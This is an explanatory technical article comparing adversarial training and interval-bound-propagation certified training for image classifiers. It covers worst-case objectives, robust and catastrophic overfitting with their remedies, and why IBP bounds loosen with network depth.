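# Underfitting in certified training and robust overfitting in adversarial training

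## What do adversarial and certified training each minimise?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small changes to its input to cause a mistake. Most neural networks have little of this ability, and a change to a photograph that no person would notice often changes the predicted class. Adversarial training and certified training are two families of methods that try to fix this. Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns and trains it on the altered images that the attack finds. Certified training computes a bound on the worst effect any small change could have and trains the network to improve that bound, so that software can later prove that a given prediction stays the same under every such change.

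Adversarial training tends to produce networks that are robust on their training images but much less robust on new ones. Networks from certified training often lack a robustness proof even for a large share of their training images. Experiments published since 2023 have cast doubt on the common view that certified training is limited by weak optimisation and too little capacity, and not by poor generalisation. The cause matters because weak optimisation and low capacity call for better optimisers and larger networks, whereas poor generalisation calls for more data.

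### The worst case inside a small ball

Both families start from the same objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image and y for its correct label. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The perturbation δ is what the attacker adds to the image, and the perturbation radius ε caps its size. Under the ℓ∞ norm, that size is the largest change to any single pixel value, while under the ℓ2 norm it is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the δ that gives the highest loss. In the outer minimisation, the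 trainer looks for weights that keep this highest loss low.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly at a useful scale. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Every practical method therefore replaces the maximum with something computable, and the two families differ in whether that substitute is below or above the true maximum.

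### Estimating from below: projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ ball it usually starts from a random point near the image and repeats one update:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) ]

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction, and the projection Π then moves any value that is now more than ε from the original back to that limit. After the attack has repeated this for some number of steps, adversarial training updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image, just as ordinary training does on the original image.

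That final point lies inside the ball, so the loss PGD finds there is a lower bound on the maximum over the ball. The size of the gap is an empirical question, and Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that it is small. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated, much higher maxima might exist.

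Attacks sometimes miss perturbations that change a network's prediction. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a small network that still classified a handwritten eight correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify it as a two. More generally, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial training cannot guarantee anything about the robustness it achieves, because it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

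### Estimating from above: interval bound propagation

Certified training needs an upper bound on the true worst case. The simplest way to get one is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues turned into a practical training method. IBP replaces the image with a box, giving each pixel value a lower and an upper limit, and passes the box through the network layer by layer. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading certified training methods are based on IBP.

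A box has a centre μ and a radius r in each coordinate. An affine layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant b, transforms them as follows:

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

The bars denote the absolute value of each weight, since a negative weight spreads the output as much as a positive one of the same size. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The usual activation function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. It never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to both limits.

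Suppose a neuron with weights 2 and −3 and constant 0.1 receives inputs 0.6 and 0.4, each of which can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction. The new centre is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.1, and the new radius is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the neuron's value lies in [−0.4, 0.6]. ReLU turns this into [0, 0.6], a box with centre 0.3 and radius 0.3, which is the input to the next layer.

IBP produces an interval for each class score at the last layer. Gowal and colleagues take the worst-case combination, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit, and compute the cross-entropy loss on those scores. No perturbation in the ball can produce a higher loss. Computing this bound takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, so it is practical to do at every training step.

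Kaulen and colleagues set out the two estimates around the quantity that both kinds of training are really after:

loss at the attacked image ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from the bounds

A low value on the left may only mean that the attack failed. A high value on the right may only mean that the bound is poor. A sufficiently low value on the right does settle the matter, because then the correct class wins everywhere in the ball. (Some newer methods train on a loss that lies between the two estimates.)

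### Why the upper estimate can be far too high

Interval bounds don't record how neurons depend on each other. For example, a network can compute x − x by copying x into two neurons in the first layer and subtracting one copy from the other in the second. The output is always 0. If x lies anywhere in [−1, 1], each copy has centre 0 and radius 1. The subtraction has weights 1 and −1, so IBP computes an output interval with centre 0 and radius |1| × 1 + |−1| × 1 = 2, which is [−2, 2]. The interval is too wide because IBP uses the absolute values of the weights to compute the radius, which removes the minus sign that would have let the copies cancel.

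*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) calls this the dependency problem. Albarghouthi's textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), explains that an interval describes each value separately and records no relation between them. In the x − x example, multiplying the two layers together first would give the exact answer. In a real network, a ReLU between the layers prevents this.

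The size of the error depends heavily on the network. *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), illustrates IBP with the function 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. IBP gives [−2, 2] for the sum, [0, 2] after the ReLU and [0, 2] for the output. This output interval is exact because each input enters the calculation only once. With other weights, IBP bounds can be too loose to be useful, but training can push the weights towards values that give tighter bounds. Gowal and colleagues found that IBP bounds are often very loose on arbitrary networks but become much tighter on networks trained on the IBP loss. Certified training therefore has to produce a network that is robust and whose robustness can be verified with IBP.

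### The other route to a proof: limiting how fast the output can change

A Lipschitz-bounded network comes with a ceiling on its sensitivity. If g(x) is the list of class scores, the network is 1-Lipschitz when

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂ for every pair of inputs,

so the scores never move further than the input did. Brau and colleagues explain the usual way to build one. When layers follow one another, their sensitivities multiply at worst, so a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz. ReLU qualifies already. A linear layer qualifies if its matrix never lengthens a vector, and designers can enforce that through the way they construct the matrix.

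The proof for a given image then needs only its margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, showed that a 1-Lipschitz network is provably robust at ℓ2 radius ε when the margin exceeds √2·ε. A perturbation of length ε can lower the correct score by a and raise another class's score by b only if a² + b² ≤ ε². The reduction in the margin, a + b, is therefore at most √2·ε, reached when a = b = ε/√2.

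Suppose the margin is 0.25. At radius 36/255, or about 0.141, the proof requires a margin above 0.200, so it succeeds. At 72/255 it requires more than 0.399, so it fails. The largest radius this margin can certify is 0.25/√2, or roughly 45/255. Failure at 72/255 does not mean a successful attack exists there, since the scores may well change more slowly than the upper bound used in the proof.

During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·ε times the network's Lipschitz constant to every wrong class's score before computing the loss. No perturbation of length ε can raise a wrong class's score relative to the correct class's by more than that, so the resulting cross-entropy is an upper bound on the inner maximum. Lipschitz training therefore minimises an upper bound, as IBP does, but computes it quite differently.

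IBP suits perturbations bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, whose ball is already a box, while most Lipschitz-bounded networks work with ℓ2 perturbations. Both are usually tested on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels in colour, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Work on IBP usually reports ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 and 8/255, where 255 is the number of brightness steps in each colour channel. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 as the common choice for Lipschitz-bounded networks.

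Results at these radii are not directly comparable, because the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 guarantees cover different perturbations. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists proofs of robustness for 62.6% of test images at ℓ∞ 2/255 from one IBP-based method and for 70.6% at ℓ2 36/255 from its own Lipschitz-bounded network, but the higher figure does not make the second network more robust. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves the image about 111/255 in ℓ2 distance, far outside the second guarantee. Shifting a single value by 36/255 stays within the second guarantee but is far outside the first.

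### What the accuracy figures measure

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly at every point of the ball, and for most networks nobody can compute it. Attacked accuracy, the share still correct under a particular attack, overestimates it, because a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed. Certified accuracy, the share that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust, underestimates it. For one network at one radius,

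certified ≤ true robust ≤ attacked ≤ clean,

as long as the attack counts the unaltered image among its attempts.

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, and the fast bound used in training can differ from the one used for the final score. Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP but scored their networks with an exact solver. If the solver did not finish an image within ten minutes, they used a looser method, and they counted any image still undecided as a failure.

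Mao and colleagues trained the same convolutional architecture with PGD and with IBP, which gives a sense of how wide the bracket can be. These are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |

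The zeros are estimates, because the verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images and certified none of them. They show that robustness is very hard to prove for the PGD-trained networks, not that those networks are fragile. For the IBP-trained networks, certified and attacked accuracy are nearly equal, so true robust accuracy is known to within about 0.2 percentage points. But at 2/255, IBP training gives much lower clean and attacked accuracy than PGD training. At 8/255, its clean accuracy is still lower, while the attacked accuracies are almost equal.

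### Splitting the test error in two

All the figures in that table come from test images, and a test figure alone cannot say why it is low. A network may have failed to learn its training images, or it may have learned them in a way that does not carry over. The generalisation gap separates the two cases. It is accuracy on the training set minus accuracy on the test set, for the same measure of accuracy and with the same attack or verifier on both sets. Error is 100% minus accuracy, so

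certified test error = certified training error + generalisation gap.

Test error is, by definition, training error plus the gap between training and test error. Separating the two is useful because networks with similar test errors can differ greatly in how much comes from each. For example, a hypothetical certified network with proofs for 60% of its training images and 55% of its test images has a test error of 45%, made up of 40 points of training error and 5 points of gap. A hypothetical adversarially trained network with accuracy under attack of 90% on the training set and 50% on the test set has a test error of 50%, made up of 10 points of training error and 40 points of gap.

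Lecture slides from IIT Kharagpur define underfitting as a model's failure to reach a sufficiently low error on its training set, and overfitting as too large a gap between training and test error. The remedies differ. A deep learning textbook from Manning lists better-tuned gradient descent, a better-suited architecture and more capacity as ways to improve fit. For improving generalisation, it lists work on the dataset, early stopping (ending training before test performance declines) and regularisation (penalties or constraints that discourage the network from fitting quirks of the training set). Manning's summary of the chapter puts a larger or better dataset first among the cures for overfitting. By the same reasoning, extra data seems wasted on a network that mostly underfits, because the network has not yet made use of the images it has.

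In robust training, the terms "underfitting" and "overfitting" need a stated measure, because a network can underfit by certified accuracy while fitting its clean training images easily. A wide gap between training and test accuracy does not show that training went on too long, since test accuracy may still be rising, but more slowly than training accuracy.

More seriously, the two terms are not independent. Stronger regularisation usually narrows the gap and raises the training error, so how the total divides depends partly on how the network is tuned. Mao and colleagues found that certified networks trained with published settings often overfitted strongly, and they increased a penalty on the size of the weights until training and validation performance roughly matched. A small gap in a network tuned that way is partly due to the penalty, so it is not evidence that certified training does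 not overfit.

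## Why do adversarially trained networks get worse on new data as training continues?

In ordinary training, test accuracy usually holds steady or keeps improving long after a network has fitted its training images, so practitioners tend to train for as long as they can. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting in their paper, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

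### The original experiments

Their main run repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, with a 10-step PGD attack and a Wide ResNet, a common image classifier. Training lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped by a factor of 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Attacked test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first drop, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. Meanwhile, clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so monitoring only clean accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

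The same thing happened on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small images like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes) and ImageNet (a far larger collection of photographs). The figures below are test errors under attack, in percent. "Best" is the lowest error during training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best | Final | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
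| SVHN | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 76/255 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows deserve less weight because Rice and colleagues continued training published networks instead of starting from scratch, and because the curves were noisy. The final ℓ∞ error had a standard deviation of almost 9 points, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 23 points.

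*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports training accuracy for a similar run, which used a smaller network (PreAct ResNet-18) with the same dataset, radius and schedule. Around the best epoch, accuracy under attack was about 60% on the training set and 53% on the test set. After 200 epochs, it was 84% and 43%. Split as before, the test error rose from 47 points (40 of training error and 7 of gap) to 57 points (16 of training error and 41 of gap). When the network did best on new images, it still failed on about two-fifths of its training images under attack. Adversarial training fits the training set well only if it continues past the epoch with the best test accuracy.

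Adversarially trained networks can fit attacked training images closely. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured a final error of 10.7% on training images and 62.8% on test images under AutoAttack, a group of strong attacks widely treated as the standard test. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) used a larger network with no explicit regularisation and reached almost 100% accuracy on training images attacked with PGD.

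### What the drop in the learning rate does

The overfitting starts right after the learning rate drops abruptly, but lowering the rate gradually did not prevent it. Rice and colleagues tried a straight line, a cosine curve and several other schedules. These made the error curves smoother, but none of the networks reached as low an error as with the abrupt drop.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, moved the learning rate drop to different epochs. Robust overfitting began right after the drop wherever they put it, and larger drops made it worse. It did not appear during the run when there was no drop.

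Wang and colleagues explain this by treating training as a contest between the trainer and the attacker. At a high learning rate, the weight updates are too coarse to fit the details of individual attacked images, so the two sides reach a balance. Lowering the rate makes the updates smaller, which lets the network draw more intricate boundaries around single images. To test this, they collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and ran it on them again after epoch 150. The network classified most of them correctly if the learning rate had been lowered, but fewer than 25% if it had not.

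This could even lower test accuracy. Suppose an attack adds faint dog-like patterns to a picture of a cat, and the network learns to call the result a cat. It has then partly learned to associate dog-like patterns with cats, which makes real dogs easier to attack. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that if the network mistook class A for class B on training images before the drop, it tended to mistake B for A more often on test images afterwards. Without a drop, there was almost no such correlation.

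Robust overfitting can occur without a drop in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained on SVHN with a starting rate of 0.01, test error began rising before any drop. Overfitting seems to depend on the rate being low enough for the network to fit the training data closely. Keeping the rate high throughout training is a poor remedy, though, because the drop also produces the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from some point in training).

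### Larger networks

When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their CIFAR-10 network, its best test error under attack fell from 43.2% to 41.8%, and its final error fell from 51.4% to 48.8%. The larger network's error still rose 7 points between its best and final checkpoints. These results suggest that overfitting doesn't come simply from having too many weights, so using a smaller network is unlikely to cure it.

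As network width increased, the final test error fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent that also occurs in ordinary training. Extra capacity and extra training time therefore have different effects, even though both let a network fit its training set more closely. An improvement from a larger network also does not show that the smaller one was only underfitting.

### Early stopping against other remedies

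Early stopping needs only a few images held out from training. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set and kept the checkpoint with the lowest error on them under attack. Its error on attacked test images was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint they would have picked using the test set.

They then compared this with the usual cures for overfitting. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties discourage large weights. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, while mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 unlabelled images and uses an ordinary classifier to label them. All these runs used a PreAct ResNet-18 at ℓ∞ 8/255, and the figures are attacked test errors in percent:

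| Remedy | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on a validation set | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4 | 51.4 or 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Semi-supervised data | 40.2 | 47.1 |

Rice and colleagues give two final values for the ℓ2 penalty, in different places. Weak penalties didn't remove the overfitting, and strong ones removed it only by making the network do about as badly on its training images as on its test images. Only the extra data clearly improved on early stopping alone. It still needed early stopping, because test error with the extra data swung by almost 10 points from epoch to epoch.

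Early stopping also explains much of the apparent advance of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, over PGD training. TRADES minimises the loss on clean images plus a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Its reported attacked error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 came from an early checkpoint but was compared with a late checkpoint of PGD training. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES to the end of a full schedule, its error rose from 44.1% at best to 50.6%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same architecture and attack.

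### Hard examples and small losses

Early stopping works even though we don't know what goes wrong later in training. One group of explanations attributes the problem to particular training images. Some images already look a little like another class, and an attack can make them truly ambiguous, yet the network is still trained to assign them to the original class with full confidence. Dong and colleagues argue that the label is then in effect wrong for the attacked image, even if it is right for the original, and that the network can fit it only by memorising. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues similarly from a mismatch between the labels that attacked images get and the labels they should have.

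Dong and colleagues first checked whether networks can memorise attacked images. With random labels, TRADES reached nearly 100% training accuracy under attack, but plain PGD training failed to converge. The researchers also trained two networks from different random starts and ranked the training images by loss. The rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, where 1 means identical order. How hard an image is to fit therefore depends mostly on the image rather than on the training run.

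Their remedy penalises the network when its predictions move far from a running average of its earlier predictions on the same image, which keeps it from becoming too confident. With this penalty, at ℓ∞ 8/255, test accuracy under attack fell by 0.96 points between the best and final checkpoints instead of 7.72, and final accuracy rose from 44.92% to 54.83%. This is good evidence that overconfident fitting matters, though the penalty applies to every image, not only the hard ones.

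Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images separately. After the learning rate dropped, accuracy on the easy images barely changed, while accuracy on the hard ones began to rise just as accuracy on attacked test images began to fall. Removing hard images from adversarial training improved test robustness more than removing them from ordinary training improved clean accuracy. Because it is difficult to know how many to remove, Lee and colleagues keep them all and lower each label's target confidence in proportion to the image's difficulty.

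Mislabelled images in the dataset are a less well-supported explanation for robust overfitting than correctly labelled images that become ambiguous under attack. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) presents evidence that adversarial training avoids memorising some of the mislabelled images. A ResNet-50 classified 99.98% of its clean training images correctly after ordinary training, but only 86.03% after adversarial training at ℓ2 radius 1.0.

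Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They removed images with large losses at epoch 100, just before robust overfitting would begin, and the network still overfit. Overfitting disappeared when they instead removed images with small losses throughout training. Most of the effect came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped.

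That last detail makes the two accounts more compatible, because a hard image that the network has just memorised also has a small loss. But they still don't fully agree, because if the very hardest images did most of the damage, removing large-loss images at epoch 100 should have helped. Perhaps the damage comes from moderately hard images, which the network can fit only once its updates become small, but neither study tests this directly. Yu and colleagues' result also has a simpler possible explanation. Dropping an image whenever its loss is small stops the network from fitting any image too closely, so the experiment can't show whether the harm comes from particular images or from overfitting to images in general.

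Yu and colleagues built two remedies that raise the loss on any image where it falls below a threshold. One of them, which simply scales the loss up, closed the gap between the best and final checkpoints, but most of its apparent gain in robustness was false. On a PreAct ResNet-18 at ℓ∞ 8/255, its accuracy against 20-step PGD was 56.90% at best and 56.87% at the end of training. Against AutoAttack, its final accuracy was only 26.93%, compared with 42.08% for plain adversarial training.

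The other remedy shifts the weights in a direction that raises the small losses. It held up under AutoAttack, with an accuracy of 50.70% at its best and 50.32% at the end of training. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that images with a loss below 0.5 made up more than 40% of the training set after the drop in plain adversarial training, but about 20% with this remedy.

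### Sharp minima

Another explanation concerns the sharpness of the minimum that training reaches. A minimum of the loss is sharp if a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply, and flat if it does not. The loss on test images has a slightly different shape from the loss on training images, so its minimum is in a slightly different place. This mismatch raises the test loss much more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one.

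Stutz and colleagues made this measurable. Write R(w) for the loss under attack with weights w, and ν for a random change to those weights. Their average-case measure is

average over ν of R(w + ν) − R(w),

where ν can be up to half the size of the weights in each layer, and a lower value means a flatter minimum. The measure worsened as robust overfitting set in. Across many networks and training methods, it had a correlation of 0.85 with the attacked test loss. A worst-case version, which looks for the most damaging ν within a much smaller range, had a correlation of only 0.54.

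Flatness does not guarantee low test error under attack. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat minima, was the flattest of the main methods in the comparison by the average-case measure (0.28), but its final test error under attack was 58.6%. AutoAugment, which applies varied transformations to the training images, was less flat (0.49) but had an error of 54.0%. Sharpness could also be a result of memorising images rather than a separate cause of robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues make the related objection that linking sharper minima to robust overfitting does not explain what makes the minima sharp.

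### What weight perturbation and weight averaging achieve

Whatever the causal story, flatness has led to one of the most effective remedies. Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the images:

min over w of [ max over v of R(w + v) ], with ‖v‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ in each layer

Before each update, the method shifts the weights by a small v that raises the loss on the current batch of images. It computes the update at the shifted weights, then removes the shift. The fraction γ is usually between 0.1% and 1%. The extra step adds about 8% to training time.

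*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that perturbing the weights adversarially during training raised the final accuracy under attack of a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 from 44.44% to 54.73%. The best checkpoint improved much less, from 52.79% to 55.39%, so most of the benefit came from preventing the late decline, with a smaller gain beyond what early stopping provides. On a larger Wide ResNet, the best checkpoint's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.60% to 54.04%. Random weight perturbations worked much less well because they flattened the loss minimum only when they were large enough to disrupt training.

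Weight averaging is simpler. It keeps an average of the weights from many points in training and uses that average as the final network. Stutz and colleagues tested both methods on a ResNet-18 at ℓ∞ 8/255, with these errors under AutoAttack in percent:

| Method | Final training error | Final test error | Test error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 10.7 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
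| Weight averaging | 10.0 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| Weight perturbation | 43.1 | 54.3 | 53.6 |

Averaging alone did not prevent robust overfitting. Perturbation nearly prevented it by keeping the network from fitting its training images closely, as the first column shows. Training error was four times as high, and the gap shrank from 52 points to 11. With early stopping, the three methods differ by less than 2 points on a test of 1,000 images, which is too little to rank them with confidence.

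Averaging can do better when combined with knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from another network's softer predictions instead of relying only on the hard labels. When Dong and colleagues combined the two, the fall in accuracy against 10-step PGD shrank from 7.72 points to 1.09, and final accuracy was 53.80%.

### How large the effect is in recent recipes

A ResNet-18 trained with plain PGD on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 loses roughly 8 points of accuracy against PGD between its best and final checkpoints, and about 6 points against AutoAttack. With weight perturbation or softer targets, the drop is often 1 point or less. How much accuracy a current recipe loses therefore depends mainly on whether it includes one of these remedies.

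*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested Muon, a newer optimiser that reshapes each update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Muon improved the early and middle stages of training, but the final checkpoint could still be much less robust than the best one, and the paper recommends choosing checkpoints by their accuracy under attack on a validation set. Changing the objective has had mixed results. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) finds the same decline in a method that guards against shifts in the whole data distribution. It attributes the decline to the method ignoring statistical error, the difference between a finite training set and the distribution behind it. By contrast, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA-AT, a reformulation of adversarial training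 whose best and final checkpoints perform about equally well. With early stopping, however, it is only about as good as the older methods.

Robust overfitting also depends on the perturbation radius. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared ℓ∞ radii from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found much milder robust overfitting at 2/255. Wang and colleagues found that it peaks near 10/255 and weakens at larger radii. The contrast with certified training should therefore be greater at 8/255 than at 2/255.

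### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from robust overfitting, despite the similar name. It occurs in fast adversarial training. PGD training is slow because every update needs a multi-step attack, so fast adversarial training instead uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step. In catastrophic overfitting, the network suddenly loses almost all its robustness to stronger attacks, though it still resists the single-step attack.

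Running PGD on some training images distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. After catastrophic overfitting, accuracy collapses even on these images, because the network has learned to resist one weak attack and the training loss is no longer a good estimate of the worst-case loss. After robust overfitting, accuracy stays high on the training images and falls only on new images, under the same attack used in training.

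Robust overfitting can happen without a collapse. When Rice and colleagues used FGSM with a step of 10/255 on a long schedule, the network eventually collapsed. A step of 7/255 prevented the collapse, but robust overfitting still raised test error under attack from 53.7% to 59.8%. A shorter run of 50 epochs, with a learning rate that rose and then fell, avoided both problems and finished with an error under attack of 53.2%.

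Early stopping on a validation set can recover a checkpoint from before the collapse if the validation attack is stronger than FGSM, but the collapse still ends useful training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that its base method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs, and that tying the weights to their running average prevented this. Another way to prevent the collapse is to add a certified loss, as in methods that train on a loss between the attack loss and the certified bound.

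## How well do networks trained on interval bounds fit their own training data?

An adversarially trained network can classify about 90% of its training images correctly under attack if training runs long enough. The comparable figure for IBP training is training certified accuracy, which is certified accuracy measured on the training images. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, used it to measure how well networks of different depths and widths fit their training data. (Yuhao Mao is also the first author of CTBENCH.)

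### More layers, more neurons

One paper trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 2/255. Training certified accuracy rose with depth up to 7 layers and then fell, even though extra layers add capacity and should let a network fit its training images at least as well. A second series varied the width of CNN7, the seven-layer network used in most work on IBP, from 0.5 to 16 times the standard. Accuracy rose with every increase in width, but by less each time. The paper plots both series as curves without stating the values, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

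The drop beyond 7 layers is underfitting because it occurs on the training data, and too few weights cannot be the cause. Deep networks can be harder to train for other reasons, but Mao and colleagues found a more specific explanation in the bounds themselves.

They certified the training images with IBP alone, which is the weakest verifier in common use. This choice makes little difference for IBP-trained networks. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues compared verifiers on test images at ℓ∞ 2/255. For an IBP-trained network, IBP certified 54.22% and a verifier that needs far more computation certified 55.99%. For MTL-IBP, a newer method that trains on a weighted mix of the attack loss and the IBP loss, IBP certified only 0.62% and the stronger verifier certified 64.41%. IBP-certified accuracy is therefore a fair measure of fit for plain IBP training, but it would be meaningless for some of the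 newer methods.

### Measuring how much IBP loses

Propagation tightness compares two boxes around the network's output. The optimal box is the smallest one that contains every output the network can produce from the perturbed inputs. The IBP box is the one that layer-by-layer propagation gives, and it is at least as large. For each output,

τ = radius of the optimal box / radius of the IBP box.

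At τ = 1, IBP loses nothing. Near 0, its bounds are almost useless.

Both radii have simple formulas in a linear network, which has weight matrices W₁ to W_L and no ReLUs. If every input can vary by ε, then

optimal radius = |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε and IBP radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε.

The formulas differ only in the order of operations. IBP takes the absolute values first, so terms cannot cancel, as in the x − x example.

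For example, suppose the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the second layer computes the sum and the difference of those two numbers. The outputs are 2x₁ and 2x₂, so each can vary by 2ε. IBP gives each hidden neuron a radius of 2ε and adds these radii to get 4ε for each output, so the tightness is 2ε/4ε = 0.5.

Finding the optimal box for a ReLU network takes too much computation to do routinely, so Mao and colleagues record which neurons are active for a given image and treat the network as linear around that image. This approximation is accurate for very small perturbations. They checked it against an exact solver on three-layer CIFAR-10 networks. Its error stayed below 0.3% for a PGD-trained network, and it overestimated the tightness of an IBP-trained one by about 1.2%.

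### Why the bounds widen with depth

Consider one input and one output, connected through a hidden layer of d neurons. The input's overall effect on the output is a sum of d products, one for each path through the hidden layer. Before training, the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, so most of the products cancel and the sum grows only in proportion to √d. IBP adds up the absolute values of the products, and that total grows in proportion to d. For a wide layer, the ratio works out at

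τ ≈ √(π / 2d).

With 500 hidden neurons, τ is about 0.056, so the IBP interval is about 18 times too wide.

Each further pair of layers multiplies the tightness by another factor of this kind. If every inner layer has at least d neurons, a network with L layers has a tightness of at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋. The bounds loosen exponentially with depth but only slowly with width. For seven layers and inner widths of 500, the tightness is at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so IBP intervals are more than 5,000 times too wide.

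Rescaling the initial weights doesn't improve tightness, because it changes both radii by the same factor. ReLUs raise the tightness of a wide two-layer network by a factor of only about √2, because they switch off about half the neurons at the start. Mao and colleagues measured the same trends with width and depth in ReLU networks as in linear ones.

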